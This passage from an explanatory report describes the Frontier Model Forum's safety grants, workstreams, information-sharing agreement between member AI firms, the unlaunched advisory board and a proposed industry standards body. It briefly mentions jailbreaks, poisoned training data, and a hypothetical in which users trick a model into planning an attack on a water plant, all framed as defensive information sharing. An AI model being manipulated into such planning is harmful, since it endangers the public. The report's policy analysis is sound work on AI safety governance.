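Nemesys has closer ties to the industry because it has also tested a model for Amazon, a Forum member that did not donate to the fund. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that the model gave direct answers to 44 prompts that experts thought it should definitely refuse. Nemesys was evidently willing to give a client bad news, but a company that earns money from both the fund and a Forum member has reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

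Donors can also influence research by choosing which subjects to fund. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that AI companies have an incentive to prefer safety solutions that are good for their finances, and that researchers therefore need funders outside the industry. The ARM Fund was arguing for its own kind of funding, but the AI Safety Fund's calls for proposals give the argument some support. The calls were for technical research on models and related tools, so a study of whether the companies keep their safety promises, for example, would not have fitted any of them.

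### Was it enough money?

Gizmodo called the fund "paltry" when the companies announced it, and compared it with the billions that Microsoft had put into OpenAI and the $4 billion that Amazon had recently put into Anthropic. The fund's initial $10 million is 0.25% of Amazon's investment. The fund was meant to pay outsiders, and every recipient the Forum has named is outside the donor companies, so Gizmodo was wrong to report that the fund would rely on the companies' existing teams.

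The comparison with investment is a fair measure of the companies' priorities but not of what the grants could achieve, because a good test costs far less than a frontier model. If SecureBio received an average first-round grant, the fund contributed about a third of a million dollars to a benchmark that developers were still using a year and a half after its publication. Many developers can also run the same benchmark at little extra cost.

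The case for small grants is weaker when research needs many human participants, as laboratory studies do, or has to continue for years. Models improve quickly, so tests that become too easy have to be replaced repeatedly, and a single one-year grant does not pay for that. The fund also turned down roughly nine in ten of the more than 100 proposals in its only open competition. Some were probably weak, but the Forum described the field as competitive.

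Larger programmes have since appeared, including the Alignment Project, a research fund with government, corporate and philanthropic partners. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the project has £27 million available and chose its first 60 grantees from more than 800 applications. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million, more than the AI Safety Fund awarded in either of its rounds.

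## How were the first workstreams set up, and what became of the other plans?

The Forum's technical work began with a single working group. By October 2023 the group had spent a few months agreeing on definitions, so that companies, researchers and officials could work from the same ones. The red-teaming paper was its first result. Over the next ten months the Forum split this work into five standing workstreams. The process it had promised for disclosing dangerous findings became a signed agreement only in March 2025. The planned advisory board seems never to have begun work, and the Forum no longer mentions it.

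### From one working group to five workstreams

In the Frontier Model Forum's *Year in Review*, published in December 2023, Meserole wrote that the Forum was establishing workstreams with its four founders to develop shared practices and standards. He did not name the workstreams' subjects. By 29 August 2024 the Forum had five workstreams.

Three of the workstreams dealt with specific threats: biology, cybersecurity and the security of the models themselves. The biology and cybersecurity groups study how somebody could misuse a model, for example to plan an attack. The security group studies attacks on the models, such as breaking into the systems where a company trains them.

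The other two workstreams, on safety evaluations and safety frameworks, took up questions that apply to every threat, such as how much testing is enough and how much of a test to publish. A virologist can judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work, but has no special insight into these questions.

A safety framework is a company's plan for managing the most severe risks from its models. It identifies the risks, sets capability thresholds that trigger more scrutiny or stronger safeguards, and includes tests for whether a model has reached them. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the company might require a filter for such requests before release.

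The biology and cybersecurity workstreams each had a standing group of experts from the member firms. The biology group also held workshops with specialists from universities, industry and government. The security workstream brought together the firms' cybersecurity experts. The evaluations workstream based its briefs on workshops and interviews. The dates below come from the Frontier Model Forum's list of publications.

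| Workstream | First publication | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Security of models | Foundational Security Practices | 31 July 2024 |
| Safety evaluations | Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations | 31 July 2024 |
| Safety frameworks | Components of Safety Frameworks | 8 November 2024 |
| Cybersecurity | AI for Cyber Defense | 22 November 2024 |
| Biology | Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations | 20 December 2024 |

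The security brief described, as a baseline, how firms were already protecting their models. The evaluations brief was the first in a series on the choices testers face, including whether to measure a model's absolute risk or its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond what people can already do without it.

The frameworks group had a deadline, because all the members had signed commitments at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul that required them to publish a framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The Forum published its brief on what a framework should contain three months before Paris, and all six members had published one by the time of the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Forum's *Annual Report* claims "a key role in pioneering" these frameworks. The Seoul commitments already obliged the companies to write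 them, so the Forum probably had more influence on what they contain than on whether they exist.

The cybersecurity group started with the easier half of its subject, in a brief for security professionals who wanted to use AI for defence. Its technical report on managing the risk of AI-assisted attacks followed only in February 2026. Four months later the Forum's director told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that Anthropic's Mythos had become the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Meserole (2026) argued in *The AI Security Landscape* that this fit a long trend and should have surprised nobody, but conceded that policymakers knew relatively little about the trend. Informing them is one of the Forum's jobs, so the concession also implies some criticism of the Forum.

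The biology group met bi-monthly and was the most productive of the specialist groups. In March 2025 it proposed three tiers for reporting test results: what developers should make public, what they should share only with trusted experts, and what they should keep private. Two months later it described an emerging agreement among companies on when a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream*, the group publishes only after experts have reviewed the material, because a detailed paper could help an attacker. Outsiders therefore see only part of its work.

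### The nuclear workstream

By April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's website listed four workstreams, and evaluations was no longer among them. The Forum's December 2025 annual report placed the evaluation briefs under frameworks, so the Forum had evidently merged the two. Its 2026 website lists five workstreams again, including a new one on nuclear risks.

This workstream grew out of workshops that the Forum held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Participants concentrated on civilian nuclear sites because studying weapons development would have required classified information. They worried most about the theft of material that could go into a nuclear device and sabotage that causes a large release of radiation.

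The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, the workstream's first publication, concludes that AI is more likely to speed up existing threats than to create new ones. For instance, a model could piece together a plant's layout and suppliers from scattered public information. But an attacker's main obstacle is getting nuclear material, not learning about it. The Forum therefore suggests that it may be better to focus on testing and strengthening the defences of nuclear sites than on the abilities of AI models. This suits AI companies, because it would leave much of the work to the nuclear industry. Still, nuclear experts at the workshops stressed that many of these risks resemble those facing other critical infrastructure.

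The companies have also done some work on the problem themselves. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier, built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. It was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests. Anthropic used it on conversations with its Claude models and said it would share the approach with the Forum.

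### Sharing dangerous findings

In October 2023 the companies were already developing what they called a responsible disclosure process. Some of them had found capabilities and safeguards that mattered for national security, and the Frontier Model Forum hoped to use this research as a case study. Seventeen months later, the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that all member firms had signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement.

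Much of the preparation was legal, because competitors that exchange information can violate antitrust law, and a firm that describes its model's weaknesses may reveal trade secrets. The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers. Meanwhile, it ran some small trials, alerting researchers at other member firms to jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and to OpenAI's reports on misuse. The firms were making this material public anyway, so the trials tested the channel for sharing information more than the firms' willingness to share secrets.

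The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, such as a jailbreak or poisoned training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Firms can share who may be responsible, how the attack works and what technical traces it leaves.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

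Suppose a company finds that a group of users has tricked its model into planning an attack on a water plant. The trick is a vulnerability, the group is a threat, and the model's ability to plan the attack is a capability of concern. A competitor that learns of all three can try the trick on its own model, look for the same group among its users and test for the same ability.

Only member firms may receive the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, such as improving safeguards, designing evaluations and preparing for incidents. A firm may not use what it learns about a competitor's model just to improve its own product.

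Less is known about what the firms have exchanged. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* mentioned security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts. In May it wrote that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It did not give the number of reports or an example of a flaw that a firm had fixed because of a report. The details may have to stay secret, but a yearly total would reveal little.

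The most specific account of the channel in use is Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor trains a model on the answers of a more powerful one without permission. Meserole told Congress that this is a safety problem because the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. That argument is reasonable, but copying also costs the companies business, so they would have wanted to stop it anyway. A harder test of the agreement is whether companies promptly tell competitors about embarrassing weaknesses in their own models, and no public record shows how often they do.

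The Forum's founding mandate was to set up channels between companies, governments and others, and so far it has one between companies. It plans to try sharing with other frontier developers first, and is exploring how to include governments. It wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it. The Forum argues that companies would share less if telling a competitor about a near miss could trigger a legal duty to report it. This is a real difficulty, but the separation also means that regulators may not hear of near misses that companies have discussed with each other.

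In his testimony, Meserole said he would not advocate specific policy measures. He then urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels rather than create new ones, and asked for clear guidance on what firms may share under antitrust and export control law. These requests would probably count as lobbying in the broad sense that Mark Fagan described in 2023.

### The missing advisory board

The Forum promised an advisory board at least three times in 2023. Around its launch, the Forum wrote on its website that the companies would set up the board "over the coming months" to help guide its strategy. The October announcement repeated the promise, and in December Meserole listed the board among the plans for 2024. In September 2024 the Forum still expected a "global advisory board" with members from academia and civil society to inform its work.

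Two years later, the Frontier Model Forum's description of its governance was much the same, except that it no longer included the sentence about the advisory board. The Forum's list of news up to September 2026 includes no announcement of an advisory board, and the annual report names only the operating board. No named member of the advisory board has been found, nor any explanation for the change.

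Experts at the Forum's workshops advise on the subject of the workshop, such as nuclear sites. The Forum may have decided that this was enough outside advice. An advisory board, though, could have asked whether the Forum was working on the right subjects at all, or why it published so little about its information sharing. The board would have had no power to overrule the companies, so the promise to create one would have been fairly easy to keep. Without an advisory board, the only board overseeing the Forum consists of member firms' employees.

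### New members

The Frontier Model Forum had promised to admit new members, and on 20 May 2024 it announced that Amazon and Meta were joining. It still had the same six members when Meserole testified in June 2026.

It is unclear whether other companies have applied. Their absence matters most for the information-sharing agreement, because a warning about a jailbreak can't protect a company's users if the company never receives it. xAI, whose safeguards did badly in FAR.AI's tests, is not one of the six companies. The plan to share with non-members could therefore do more for safety than another exchange between companies that already talk to one another.

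### A separate standards body

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported in September 2026 that the three founders had been discussing their new body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for the industry to coordinate on testing and auditing. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) said they hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. It appears not to have launched by early December.

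The authority would go further than the Forum by setting standards for testing and incident reporting and by certifying auditors. The Forum describes good practice in testing, runs a voluntary exchange between members and has published one technical report on third-party assessments. How much difference the authority would make depends on what happens to a company that fails to comply, and Stan notes that the plan's enforcement powers have not yet emerged.

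Not all the Forum's members support the idea. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg is said to have advised President Trump against it. Meta has a seat on the Forum's operating board, which may be one reason the three companies chose to start a new body instead of strengthening the Forum. As Meta's head of global affairs, Nick Clegg welcomed the company's entry into the Forum in 2024, but he has since left Meta and become a critic of self-policing by AI companies. If Meta and others stay outside the new body, its members will still compete with companies that don't have to follow its standards.
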